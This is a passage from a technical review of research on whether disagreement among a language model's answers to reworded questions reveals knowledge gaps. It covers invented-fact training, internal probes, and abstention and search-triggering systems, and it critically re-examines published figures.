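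To predict which facts would survive, the researchers asked related questions about the correct answer. They built a set of 2,000 facts with an average of about eight related questions each, covering things such as background facts and logical implications. Their neighbourhood score multiplies the share of correct answers to the main question, p₀, by the geometric mean of the shares for the m related questions:

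Score = p₀ · (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₘ)^(1/m)

Suppose a model always gets the main question right and answers four related questions correctly 100%, 90%, 80% and 10% of the time. The score is (1 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/4), or about 0.52, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.70. A single low rate reduces the geometric mean sharply, and if the model never gets one of the related questions right, the whole score is zero.

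Among the stable correct answers, Xu and colleagues then compared the 35% with the highest scores to the 35% with the lowest. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each group lost when other speakers in the prompt mentioned a wrong candidate.

| Model | High neighbourhood score | Low neighbourhood score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 16.0 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3 30B | 17.6 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3 30B, with reasoning | 11.3 | 22.6 |
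| OLMo 2 32B | 18.7 | 28.3 |

Facts well supported by related knowledge were clearly more resistant in all four models. Resampling the main question couldn't have predicted this, because the sampled answers to nearly all of these questions already agreed perfectly. Asking related questions therefore measures something that repeating the same question misses.

The fall to 33.8% overstates how fragile the answers are in general. In the main tests, where the misleading context was limited to a single item, the same Qwen3 model was still 71% accurate even in the low-scoring group. Unlike rewording, these tests also give the model a reason to change its answer, because several speakers wrongly name someone else. A model could have the fact and still repeat their answer.

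A training experiment in the same study supports that reading. Xu and colleagues took 100 facts that Qwen2.5 32B got wrong and trained it on paraphrases of each question and answer. Its accuracy rose from 4.8% to 92.4%, so it had learned most of the facts, but it averaged 30.9% under misleading context. They also trained another version to keep its answers the same when related or irrelevant text came first. That version reached 93.0% without misleading context and 60.6% with it. The two versions could produce almost the same number of facts and differed mainly in how easily context changed their answers.

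## Studies with an independent record of what the model learned

A model that answers a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another may not know the answer. It may also have learned the fact but fail to produce it reliably, as *Hallucination-R1* (2026) suggests. To distinguish these cases, researchers need a record of what the model learned that doesn't depend on the answers being tested.

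With such a record, researchers could measure how often answers disagree on facts the model has learned and how often they disagree on facts it hasn't. The Bayes' rule example used invented values for both rates.

### Counting what the model read

The training data can provide an independent record of what a model learned. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that models answer a factual question better when the training data contain more related documents, and that removing those documents before training lowers performance on the fact. The removal result shows that the documents cause the improvement, whereas the correlation alone could arise because famous facts are easier for some other reason.

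*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found the same link between frequency and correct recall at ten points during one model's training. The study also measured whether answers agreed across languages, an extreme form of rewording. Agreement kept improving among languages in Latin script, but across all languages it levelled off early. Some facts may have appeared in the training data in English but never in Japanese, so the levelling off doesn't necessarily mean that the model failed to retrieve facts it had learned.

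Counting how often a corpus states a fact is difficult. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) assumes that a sentence states a fact if it mentions both entities involved. By that rule, a sentence about flying from Paris to a village in France would count as stating that Paris is the capital of France.

In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) counted how often short runs of tokens from each question and answer occurred in the public, 1.3-trillion-token training corpus of the RedPajama models. On two sets of trivia questions, the counts for the question predicted a correct answer with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The probability the model assigned to its own answer was a better predictor.

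These counts also depend on how the question is worded, which makes them a weaker check on rewording. One test question asks which two authors were responsible for the Communist Manifesto, "Published on Feb 21, 1848". Asking who wrote it would change most of the counts, even though the model was trained on the same text about Marx and Engels. The researchers reduced this problem by also counting key phrases such as "authors of Communist Manifesto". But a phrase count still partly measures how familiar the wording is, which an independent record should not do.

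Zhao and colleagues' search-engine counts are an even rougher proxy for training data. They also can't show whether disagreement between answers indicates an unfamiliar fact, because the researchers sorted the questions by whether ChatGPT's answer was correct, not by whether its answers agreed.

Two studies compare exposure with agreement across paraphrases. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) trained a series of RoBERTa models, which are similar to BERT, on increasing amounts of text. Accuracy and agreement both rose, with agreement rising fastest between 1 million and 100 million tokens. But the test tasks involved reasoning, and training on more text also improves a model's understanding of paraphrases, so the rise doesn't necessarily come from stored facts.

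*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci, 2025) compared text that models had and hadn't seen. It used sentences reporting research findings from medical abstracts in The Pile, a public training corpus, and similar sentences from abstracts that appeared after the models' training. GPT-4o-mini paraphrased each sentence five times. Seven models, six of them trained on The Pile, then classified each sentence as stating a direct cause, a conditional cause, a correlation or no relationship.

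The models' answers were no more consistent across paraphrases for sentences they had seen than for sentences they had not. This is weak evidence about factual recall because the prompt contained the sentence, so the models didn't need to recall anything. The six models trained on The Pile also did no better than guessing, with accuracies between 17.5% and 25.1%. The researchers also note that models don't necessarily memorise a text that appears in The Pile, and that memorisation may take more than 100 repetitions.

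Their data do show how stable an incompetent model's answers can be. The models gave mostly the same wrong answer across paraphrases on 60 to 75% of questions, depending on the model. The researchers attribute this to ambiguous sentences, but a bias towards one label could have the same effect. For example, a model that always answered "correlational" would be consistently wrong on 66% of the older sentences.

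Exposure records are therefore mainly useful for identifying facts a model has not learned. If an isolated fact is missing from the training data, the model almost certainly hasn't learned it, but the presence of a fact doesn't show that the model learned it.

### Teaching a model invented facts

Researchers can get a cleaner record by inventing facts and teaching them to a model. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of 100,000 fictional people. Each biography gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work in six sentences. For instance, Anya Briar Forger studied Communications at MIT and worked at Meta.

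They trained small models from scratch on the biographies alone. They then trained the models further on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested them on questions about the other half. Before the test, the models had been trained on text containing every answer and on the question format, but not on the test questions.

With one biography per person, the models memorised the text. When continuing a biography, they got the first token of each attribute right more than 99% of the time. Yet they answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. The result hardly changed with a model more than five times larger and 1,350 passes through the data. Varying the training text made the difference:

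| Training text for each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One biography | 9.7% |
| Five biographies in different words, with the facts in the same order | 41% |
| The same six sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five biographies in different words and different orders | 96.6% |

Allen-Zhu and Li explained this with a probe, a simple classifier that tries to read a fact from the model's internal state at a chosen point in the text. With one biography per person, the probe identified the employer about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where it became almost perfect. The model had tied the employer to everything earlier in the biography rather than to the person's name. With five varied biographies per person, the probe could read all six facts almost perfectly before the text had stated any of them. A question supplies only the name, so the model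 can answer it only if it has tied the facts to the name.

The model with one biography per person has a knowledge gap in the sense used here, because it can't use the facts to answer questions, even though it read each of them hundreds of times and can recite them. Allen-Zhu and Li asked about each attribute in a single wording, so their results don't show whether its answers would change if the questions were reworded. Whether a model can use a fact also doesn't depend only on how that fact appeared in training. When some people had varied biographies, the model got better at answering questions about people who had only one.

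*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) adapts the same biographies and also treats varied text as crucial for knowledge rather than memorisation. *The Future of Facts* (2026) uses invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. It trains models on several phrasings of each fact, then tests whether they can name the cure and whether they accept the right cure and reject a wrong one.

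### Planted facts under reworded questions

In *The Cost of Compression*, Wang, Xu and Guo (2026) ran the experiment closest to the one needed. They paired random names with digits from 0 to 9 and taught the pairs to existing models through LoRA adapters, using two training sentences per fact. They then asked about the facts in several forms under greedy decoding, and also about names they hadn't taught. Guessing gives a 90% error rate. The table shows the error rates for a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

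| Facts taught | Direct question | Paraphrased | Relation reworded | Untaught names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 3.5% | 15.2% | 19.4% | 88.9% |
| 2,048 | 5.2% | 19.6% | 23.8% | 90.1% |
| 8,192 | 33.4% | 57.1% | 62.6% | 89.7% |
| 28,672 | 84.6% | 87.8% | 89.1% | 90.2% |

When the model was taught 512 facts, it clearly learned nearly all of them, but it made errors about four times as often when the question was paraphrased. The model was therefore sensitive to wording even on facts it had stored, and the evidence that it had stored them includes a record of what it was taught.

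Wang and colleagues report errors for each wording separately, without an agreement score. If they asked about the same facts in both forms, the error rates limit how often the answers could have disagreed. With 512 facts, the model got 3.5% of the direct questions and 15.2% of the paraphrases wrong, so it must have answered the direct question correctly and the paraphrase wrongly for between 11.7% and 15.2% of the facts. A check with a single rewording would therefore have wrongly flagged between 12% and 16% of the correct direct answers, and further rewordings could only add to the false alarms. The share wrongly flagged would be 15 to 21% with 2,048 facts. With 8,192, it would be 36 to 86%, a range too wide to be of much use.

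Bayes' rule also requires the rate at which answers disagree on facts the model never learned, which can't be calculated from the error rates. If the model picked a random digit each time someone reworded a question about an untaught name, two answers would disagree 90% of the time, and the check would catch nearly every gap. If the model always answered 7, its answers would never disagree, and the check would catch none. The error rate would be about 90% in both cases. The models' raw outputs would show which case applies.

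#### Facts that a model stores badly

Wang and colleagues have a theory of why a model gets facts wrong after reading them. Suppose each fact has K equally likely answers. Storing one exactly takes log₂ K bits, or about 3.32 bits for ten digits, so a memory of 160 bits can hold about 48 facts. If a learner has to spread B bits over M facts, its lowest possible error rate D on those facts satisfies

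log₂ K − h(D) − D log₂(K − 1) = B/M,

where h(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D). With 500 facts in 160 bits, each fact gets 0.32 bits, and D is about 0.65. The learner would get at least 65% of the facts wrong, although it had read all of them. If N is the number of possible questions, the total error is at least

(M/N) · D + (1 − M/N)(1 − 1/K).

The first term comes from facts the learner stored badly, and the second from facts it was never taught. With 500 of 5,000 facts taught, the terms add up to 0.1 × 0.65 + 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.875.

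The theory covers random facts and an ideal learner, and it does not account for wording. But it describes a state between knowing and not knowing, which could explain some disagreement between wordings. A badly stored fact would plausibly leave a narrow margin between the right answer and its competitors, so a new wording could change the answer. The results fit this reasonably well. The gap between direct and paraphrased questions grew from 11.7 to 23.7 points as the model had to store more facts, then nearly vanished once the model was close to guessing on everything.

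Another of their experiments shows that exposure to a fact during training does not guarantee that a model learns it. They taught Qwen3-8B 8,192 facts with adapters of different sizes, using the same number of passes through the data for each. The error rate on direct questions was 70.4% with the smallest adapter and 10.5% with the largest.

These figures may not carry over to ordinary facts. Two training sentences per fact offer little variety by Allen-Zhu and Li's standard, so part of the sensitivity to paraphrase may come from how the researchers taught the facts. A model's answers could be much more stable for a fact that appeared in its training data in hundreds of phrasings.

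Researchers can also remove facts from a model, which they call unlearning. The record of what was removed can also be wrong. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) probes a model before and after unlearning. If both probes confidently classify an example as marked for removal, the method counts this as evidence that a trace of the information remains.

None of these studies combines a controlled record of what the model learned with a paraphrase agreement score for the same factual questions. Research on knowledge editing, which overwrites individual facts in a trained model, keeps such a record and may contain this comparison. In a simple experiment, researchers could teach a model 1,000 invented facts, hold back another 1,000, ask about all of them in ten checked wordings, and compare the entropy of the answers in the two groups. Varying the number of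 phrasings in training would show how much the false alarms depend on how the model learned the facts.

### Evidence from inside the model

For real facts, researchers can look for traces of knowledge in a model's internal activations. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For each wording q of a question, they calculate

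K(q) = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer)

and the model's knowledge of the fact is the average of K(q) over all wordings. The scores can come from the model's outputs, such as the probability of each answer, or from a probe that reads its internal state.

One question is which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" only 0.012. Pairing each of the two acceptable answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Ranking by probability put the acceptable answer higher in three of them, and the probe did so in all eight.

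The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three models. The probe beat every output-based score for all three models and all four kinds of fact, by an average relative margin of 40%. The margin was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one though the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 tries.

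If the probe is right, a model that answers a question wrong every time may still know the fact. However, picking the right answer from a list is easier than producing it, and the probe may respond partly to something other than knowledge. The researchers trained the probe with the model's greedy answers as correct examples and high-temperature samples as wrong ones, so it could have learned to prefer tidy, typical answers. When the model hadn't produced the reference answer, they added it to the list by hand, and the reference answer is always tidy. Adding an equally tidy wrong answer would test whether the probe favors tidiness.

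Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs that a model recognises a name. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, they found some features active mainly on the names of known players, films, cities and songs, and others active mainly on unknown names.

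When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" feature in Gemma 2 2B, the model declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. When they strengthened the "known" feature, it made up details about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist.

The labels behind the features depend on the model's answers, because an entity counted as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. The researchers ran one independent check, on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. As expected, the "unknown" features were active more often on these titles and the "known" features less often.

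Neither study shows whether internal evidence agrees with answers across rewordings. Gekhman and colleagues' definition averages over all wordings, but they used only one per question to save computation. Ferrando and colleagues' features concern the entity, not the particular fact, so a model could recognise a player without having learned where he was born. The features also depend partly on how the name is written. The misspelling "Michael Joordan" activates the "unknown" feature, so a typo in a reworded question could change the internal signal as well as the answer.

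An experiment by Tan and colleagues provides indirect evidence that the two kinds of signal differ. A classifier that read internal activations detected many of the wrong answers on which all 16 samples had agreed, so the activations contain some information about errors that agreement between repeated answers does not.

### Comparing with other behaviour

A weaker check compares a model's answers with its behaviour on a different task. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten models questions such as which of two rivers is longer, and separately asked for the length of each. The models' choices often contradicted their own numbers, and they would have been right more often if they had followed the numbers. The order in which the prompt mentioned the two items was the strongest misleading cue tested. Qwen3-1.7B was nearly twice as likely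 to be right when the larger item was in the position the model favoured. Swapping two names can therefore make answers disagree even when the model can supply both numbers it needs.

Li and colleagues provide some support for calling agreement "memory strength". After scoring the agreement across seven rewordings, they showed each model a short statement that contradicted its answer. The model could keep its answer, accept the new one or choose "uncertain". On both sets of questions, all six models kept their original answer more often when the agreement score was higher. Agreement therefore reflects how firmly a model holds an answer, although the original answer didn't have to be correct.

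## Trials of prompts and systems that act on disagreement

Even if disagreement only shows how unstable a model's answer is, a program could use it to decide whether to show the answer, withhold it or search for more information. Several groups have built such programs. Others have tried to get the same benefit with less computation, through a prompt or further training.

### Rewording and answering in one call

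The multi-call procedure sends the model each rewording separately and compares the answers. Faghih and colleagues tried what they call self-paraphrasing, which needs only one call. In a single prompt, they tell the model to write several paraphrases of the question, use them to work out what the user wants, and then give one final answer. They also tell it, twice, to say so if it doesn't know.

They tested seven models on part of SimpleQA. Each cell shows the result with the ordinary prompt, then with self-paraphrasing.

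| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 51.3% → 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 10.6% → 8.0% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 53.6% → 62.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.0% → 5.8% | 39.2% → 54.0% | 56.7% → 40.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% → 2.0% | 3.7% → 10.8% | 95.3% → 87.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.5% → 1.1% | 2.4% → 21.8% | 97.2% → 77.1% |
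| Qwen 3 8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 49.0% → 19.7% |

Faghih and colleagues conclude that self-paraphrasing improves performance for six of the seven models, but they count only right answers. With self-paraphrasing, GPT-3.5 gave about nine additional wrong answers for every additional right one, and Qwen 3 8B gave more than twenty. The share of GPT-3.5's attempts that were right fell from 19% with the ordinary prompt to 15% with self-paraphrasing. Only GPT-4.1 clearly gained: its right answers rose by 2.4 points, with almost no more wrong ones. GPT-4o declined to answer more often and lost some right answers, but the share of its attempts that were right rose from 45% to 49%.

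For detecting knowledge gaps, these results are mostly discouraging. Declining to answer is a sign that a model doesn't know, and six of the seven models declined less often with the prompt. GPT-3.5 got about 90% of its additional answers wrong, so most of the questions it stopped declining were probably real gaps. The prompt doesn't provide a new signal to replace the lost one, because the model answers only once and there is nothing to compare.

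It isn't clear why the models became more likely to answer. Several paraphrases in a row may make a question look more familiar, or any long preparatory task may make a model more likely to finish with an answer. A control prompt with an equally long but irrelevant task would help separate these explanations. Using a single call is probably not the cause, since a version that wrote the paraphrases in a separate call gave much the same results in preliminary tests.

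### Adding an "I don't know" option

*Second Guess* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) describes a check that needs two model calls and no rewording. The model first answers a multiple-choice question with four options. The program then repeats the question with "I don't know" inserted at a random position as a fifth option. It keeps the original answer if the model picks it again and abstains otherwise.

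They tried this on four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. Their counts for all 1,600 answers add up as follows:

| First answer | Kept | Moved to another option | Moved to "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (956) | 807 | 138 | 11 |
| Wrong (644) | 322 | 301 | 21 |

Half of the wrong answers changed, compared with 16% of the right ones. Abstaining whenever the answer changed cut wrong answers from 40.3% of all questions to 20.1%, but it also withheld correct answers to 9.3% of all questions.

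Of the 471 answers that moved, only 32 moved to the new option, "I don't know". *SATA-BENCH* (2025) reports a similar result from a procedure in which a model keeps selecting options until it picks one that means "stop". When the stop option read "I don't know" instead of "none of the above", three models tended to select too many options, although the difference was small. So *Second Guess* works by disturbing the model's choice and has little to do with the model admitting ignorance.

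About half of the 301 wrong answers that moved to another option moved to the right one, although Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal describe the models as switching between wrong answers. With the fifth option present, the models got 960 questions right, almost the same as before. Of those, 807 were right both times, so the other 153 must have been wrong at first. Random switching among the three remaining options would have found the right answer only a third of the time. Many of the 301 errors were recoverable in the loose sense, and the program discarded the recovered answers.

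The study also has no control for the effects of changing the list of options. Inserting an option changes the letters of all the options below it, and small models often favour certain letters. Adding or removing an option can also matter, even when the model gives that option little probability. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports an example from a values survey question about the importance of family, where removing "not at all important", an answer with very little probability, could lower a model's probability for "very important" from 84% to 75%. A comparison with reshuffling the four original options and asking again, which also takes two calls, would show whether including "I don't know" adds anything.

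#### Counting refused right answers

The study's main measure charges a system for both kinds of failure:

composite risk = (wrong answers given + right answers refused) / all questions

*Second Guess* lowered the average composite risk from 40.3% to 29.4%. The best competing method, which asks the model to verify its own answer, appears to reach 32.6%, but that figure seems to leave out the right answers the model rejected. On CommonsenseQA, Llama 3.1 8B originally got 80 answers right but kept only 58 of them after verification. The published composite risk of 9% counts only the remaining wrong answers. Including the 22 rejected right answers would raise it to about 31%, and the same correction across all models and benchmarks would raise the method's average to roughly 38%. *Second Guess* therefore beats this method by more than the paper reports.

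*Second Guess* reduced composite risk most where the models were weakest, especially on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. But for Llama, Mistral and Granite, refusing every SuperGPQA question would have reduced it further. Refusing everything gives a composite risk equal to the model's accuracy, which is low on a hard exam. That would have been 32% for Llama, compared with 42% for *Second Guess*, 37% compared with 40% for Mistral, and 41% compared with 44% for Granite.

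### Starting the answer with an expression of doubt

Joo, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, change the beginning of the answer instead of rewording the question. The model first answers normally. The program then sends the question again, but starts the answer with "I am not sure but it could be" and has the model continue. A smaller model scores how strongly the two answers contradict each other. The check takes one extra call and avoids the risk that rewording changes the question's meaning.

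The researchers tested text-davinci-003, an early and now outdated OpenAI model, and labeled about 1,000 answers by hand from each of two question sets. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts, the model kept 88% of its correct answers and 45% of its wrong ones. On Natural Questions, the figures were 90% and 43%.

The doubt in the phrase made little difference. With "It must be" at the start, the model kept 83% of its right answers and 33% of its wrong ones on HotpotQA. On the full test sets, this confident phrase had an AUROC of 0.746 on HotpotQA and 0.723 on Natural Questions, and the doubtful one had 0.727 and 0.741. The probability the model assigned to its answer scored 0.739 and 0.680, so the method's advantage was clear only on Natural Questions. An opening phrase seems to be just another disturbance, like the neutral sentences that Wu and colleagues put before a question.

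Because the model got only 35% of the annotated HotpotQA questions right, the rates above mean that a changed answer is a useful sign of error, but an unchanged answer is weak evidence of correctness. The original answer was wrong about 89% of the time when the doubtful phrase changed it, and right only about half the time when it stayed the same. Joo and colleagues also tested whether the change in the model's confidence between the two prompts could identify errors among the unchanged answers, but it was mostly no better than guessing, with AUROCs near 0.5.

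The comparison step makes mistakes here as well. Asked what lies 25 miles south of Groom Lake, the model first answered "Rachel, NV", which matches the answer key, and then "Las Vegas, Nevada" after the doubtful phrase. The program wrongly scored the two answers as strongly consistent. This error cancelled out the model's change of answer, because the original answer counted as correct and a flag would have been a false alarm.

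### Refusing when the answers vary

The simplest system withholds an answer when the disagreement score passes a threshold. *When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) tested one with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The system resampled the identical question instead of rewording it, but the same kind of trade-off applies. Each model received 50 school mathematics problems, 50 exam questions and 30 instructions with a formal constraint, such as writing a sentence without digits. For each task, the system sampled five answers, took the most common one and calculated the entropy of the five.

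In 421 of the 520 sets of five answers, all five agreed, and the shared answer was wrong in 40. In the other 99, the answers varied, and the majority answer was wrong in 61. A rule that refuses whenever the answers vary therefore blocks 61 wrong answers and 38 right ones.

A more lenient rule tolerates one dissenting answer out of five. Its row in the table is approximate because it comes from rounded percentages.

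| Rule | Questions answered | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Right answers refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 520 (100%) | 419 | 101 | 0 |
| Refuse unless at least four of five agree | 490 (94%) | about 413 | about 77 | about 6 |
| Refuse unless all five agree | 421 (81%) | 381 | 40 | 38 |

The lenient rule stops about 24 wrong answers and refuses only 6 right ones, so it is worth using if a wrong answer does at least a quarter as much harm as refusing a right one. The strict rule stops another 37 wrong answers but refuses another 32 right ones. It is worth the extra refusals only if a wrong answer does roughly as much harm as a needless refusal, or more, which is probably true in medicine but may not be in a trivia app. Accuracy among the answers given rises from 81% with no rule to 84% with the lenient rule and 90% with the strict one, but this measure ignores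 the right answers that were refused.

With the strict rule, the only errors left are the 40 on which all five samples agreed.

Arana and colleagues report that coverage and accuracy stay the same for every threshold from 0 to 0.5, and they take this as evidence that the threshold needs no careful tuning. But the smallest disagreement possible among five answers is a split of four to one, which has an entropy of

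−(0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2) ≈ 0.5004.

All thresholds up to 0.5 therefore give the same rule, which is to refuse if any answer differs. With more samples, intermediate splits would appear and the choice of threshold would matter throughout the range.

The overall results also depend on the tasks with formal constraints, where the AUROC was 0.963. For those tasks, the program checked whether each response satisfied the constraint, then measured how much these verdicts varied. A system that can make this check doesn't need to estimate the chance of an error. On exam questions and mathematics problems, which come closer to testing what a model knows, the AUROC was 0.656 and 0.680, respectively.

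#### Trying again instead of refusing

The same study tested a second response to disagreement. When the answers varied, the system asked the model to reason step by step and used the new answer. Accuracy reportedly rose from 80.6% to 92.3%. Reasoning step by step on every question gave 100% accuracy but used 951,624 tokens. The selective version used 737,865, which is 22% fewer.

These accuracies are almost certainly wrong. An accuracy of 92.3% is 480 out of 520, which is the 381 stable right answers plus all 99 repaired ones, so every repair would have to have succeeded. The 100% figure would require GPT-4o mini, which got 60% of the exam questions right at first, to get all of them right once it wrote out its reasoning. The program probably counted each repaired answer as correct without grading it. The token counts may still be sound, but they show only that repairing some answers uses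 fewer tokens than repairing all of them.

### Searching when the answers disagree

A false alarm does much less harm if the system responds by running a search. If the model already knew the answer, the search wastes time and money, but the user still gets an answer. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2024) built a system called Rowen on this idea in *Retrieve Only When It Needs*. Rowen used GPT-3.5, so its scores are out of date, but the design still makes sense.

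The model answers the question with step-by-step reasoning and writes six rewordings. It answers each rewording in English, translates it into Chinese and answers the translation. A second model, Qwen-Max, answers the English rewordings too. The program then calculates two shares of matching answers, one between the languages (Z_CL) and one between the models (Z_CM), and combines them:

Z = Z_CL + α · Z_CM

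The weight α controls how much the second model counts. If Z is above a threshold, the user gets the original answer. Otherwise the system searches Google and has the model correct its reasoning with the results.

Ding and colleagues also tried other signals for triggering the search. The table gives the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA, as judged by a model trained for the purpose, and the accuracy on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. The share of questions that triggered a search appears next to each score.

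| What triggers a search | TruthfulQA | Searched | StrategyQA | Searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain GPT-3.5) | 47.9% | 0% | 61.4% | 0% |
| Disagreement across English rewordings | 51.0% | 24.5% | 65.5% | 24.0% |
| High token entropy in Llama 2 7B | 52.2% | 59.0% | 72.0% | 26.5% |
| Disagreement across languages and models | 59.3% | 23.0% | 75.6% | 20.0% |

Ordinary rewording, tested here with the question-level check from *SAC3*, did worst of the three triggers, even though it led to searches about as often as Rowen did. A likely reason is that answers in another language, or from another model, expose some errors that one model repeats under every English wording. Each half of Rowen's signal did nearly as well alone as the two combined, with comparison across languages scoring 57.4% on TruthfulQA and comparison across models scoring 56.3%.

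Yet the signal itself was not very accurate. Rowen's detector was right 59% of the time on TruthfulQA, where calling every GPT-3.5 answer untruthful would have been right 52% of the time. On StrategyQA it was right 73% of the time. Some of the improvement over plain GPT-3.5 may therefore come from other parts of the system. The prompt for the first answer tells the model to question the premises and put accuracy first, which is good advice for TruthfulQA's trick questions. On StrategyQA, Rowen searched on 20% of questions and gained 14.2 points. If the searches alone were responsible for that gain, a net 71% or so of them would have had to turn a wrong answer into a right one.

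Disagreement between languages also doesn't necessarily show a knowledge gap, because a model may have learned a fact only from English text. Ding and colleagues treat such disagreement as uncertainty about the fact. Confusing the two does little harm in a system that only has to decide whether to search.

However, searching can make answers less truthful. Factool, which averaged 12.5 searches per question on TruthfulQA, was truthful only 34.5% of the time, well below plain GPT-3.5. Ding and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant documents. Rowen averaged 1.5 searches per question on TruthfulQA and 0.5 on StrategyQA.

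They report eight model calls per question on TruthfulQA and six on StrategyQA. They must be counting a batch of parallel requests as one call, because answering six rewordings in English, in Chinese and with Qwen-Max takes 18 requests. Running the requests in parallel reduces the waiting time but not the total price.

### Training a model to agree with itself

Developers could also train a model to answer every wording of a question the same way. The model would be easier to use, but a check that relies on disagreement might then have nothing to detect.

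Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, trained three small models on multiple-choice questions that came in several wordings. The training prompt has a consistency check built in. The model has to write a paraphrase of the question, verify that the same option is correct under the paraphrase, and then choose. To measure the effect, Choi calculated each model's accuracy on three wordings of every question and took the standard deviation of the three accuracies. The score, XParaCon, is

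XParaCon = −log₂(average standard deviation over all questions),

so higher means steadier. It rose in five of six comparisons:

| Model | General knowledge: accuracy | XParaCon | Mathematics: accuracy | XParaCon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.781 → 0.798 | 2.19 → 2.63 | 0.738 → 0.685 | 1.92 → 2.32 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.697 → 0.735 | 2.66 → 2.85 | 0.344 → 0.405 | 2.73 → 2.62 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.802 → 0.821 | 2.85 → 2.92 | 0.942 → 0.951 | 4.49 → 4.86 |

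Llama became steadier on mathematics but less accurate. The score doesn't penalize the lost accuracy, because a question that the model gets wrong under all three wordings has a standard deviation of zero, the same as one it always gets right. Before training, Mistral scored as steadier than Llama on mathematics, even though it got 34% of the questions right and Llama got 74%. The score also treats different wrong answers as the same, like the labels that Faghih and colleagues compared.

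Llama's improvement is probably smaller than it looks. Choi built the benchmark from questions on which Llama had been unstable, so almost any change to the model would make it look steadier on them. The trained models also used the paraphrasing prompt while the untrained ones used a plain prompt, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the training from that of the prompt.

#### Training on rewordings that cause errors

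*Hallucination-R1* first trains a model to write rewordings that differ from one another and make a second model answer wrongly. The first model gets no reward if a judge, DeepSeek-V3, finds that the meaning has changed. These rewordings are harder than ordinary ones. When GPT-5 had answered a question correctly, it still got at least one of five rewordings wrong 15% of the time on TruthfulQA, 18% on PopQA and 26% on SimpleQuestions, another set of factual questions. For most of the smaller open models, the figure was above 70%. A check that used these rewordings would raise a false alarm on every question where one of them led to a wrong answer, so a check's error rate depends heavily on where its rewordings come from.

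The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen 3 8B on such rewordings and tested it with up to eight rewordings per question from several other models. The results on SimpleQuestions, with rewordings by DeepSeek-V3, were:

| | Right under every wording | Right under some | Right under none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.7% | 36.3% | 58.0% |
| After training | 18.3% | 17.6% | 64.0% |

Average accuracy across the wordings rose from 21.6% to 26.3%. The same pattern appeared with all four sources of rewordings, and more weakly on PopQA, which was not used in training. The model mostly became more consistent on questions it could already sometimes answer, but the number of questions it never answered correctly also rose. Training may have made some of those facts harder to recall, while other questions may previously have been answered correctly only by luck.

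#### Whether the gaps still show

These measurements give the exact rate of false alarms if being right under at least one wording counts as knowing the answer and being right under none counts as a gap. This is because a question with both right and wrong answers always has disagreeing answers. Before training, Qwen's answers disagreed on 86% of the questions it got right at least once. After training, they disagreed on 49%, so training clearly helped on these questions.

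The main experiments in *Hallucination-R1* count only right answers, as does Choi's score, so neither measures how often the wrong answers disagreed on questions that the model never got right. The table therefore combines the measured results with an assumed rate of disagreement on those questions.

| | Disagreement on gaps (assumed) | Flagged questions that are gaps | Unflagged questions that are gaps |
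|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 56% | 67% |
| After training, gaps still scatter | 80% | 74% | 41% |
| After training, wrong answers settle too | 40% | 59% | 68% |

The check improves a great deal if training leaves the wrong answers scattered. If training also makes the model repeat the same wrong answer, the check finds half the share of gaps it found before. A flag is then about as strong a sign of a gap as it was, and agreement is no better evidence that the model knows the answer. In both cases, the model would look much more reliable to its users.

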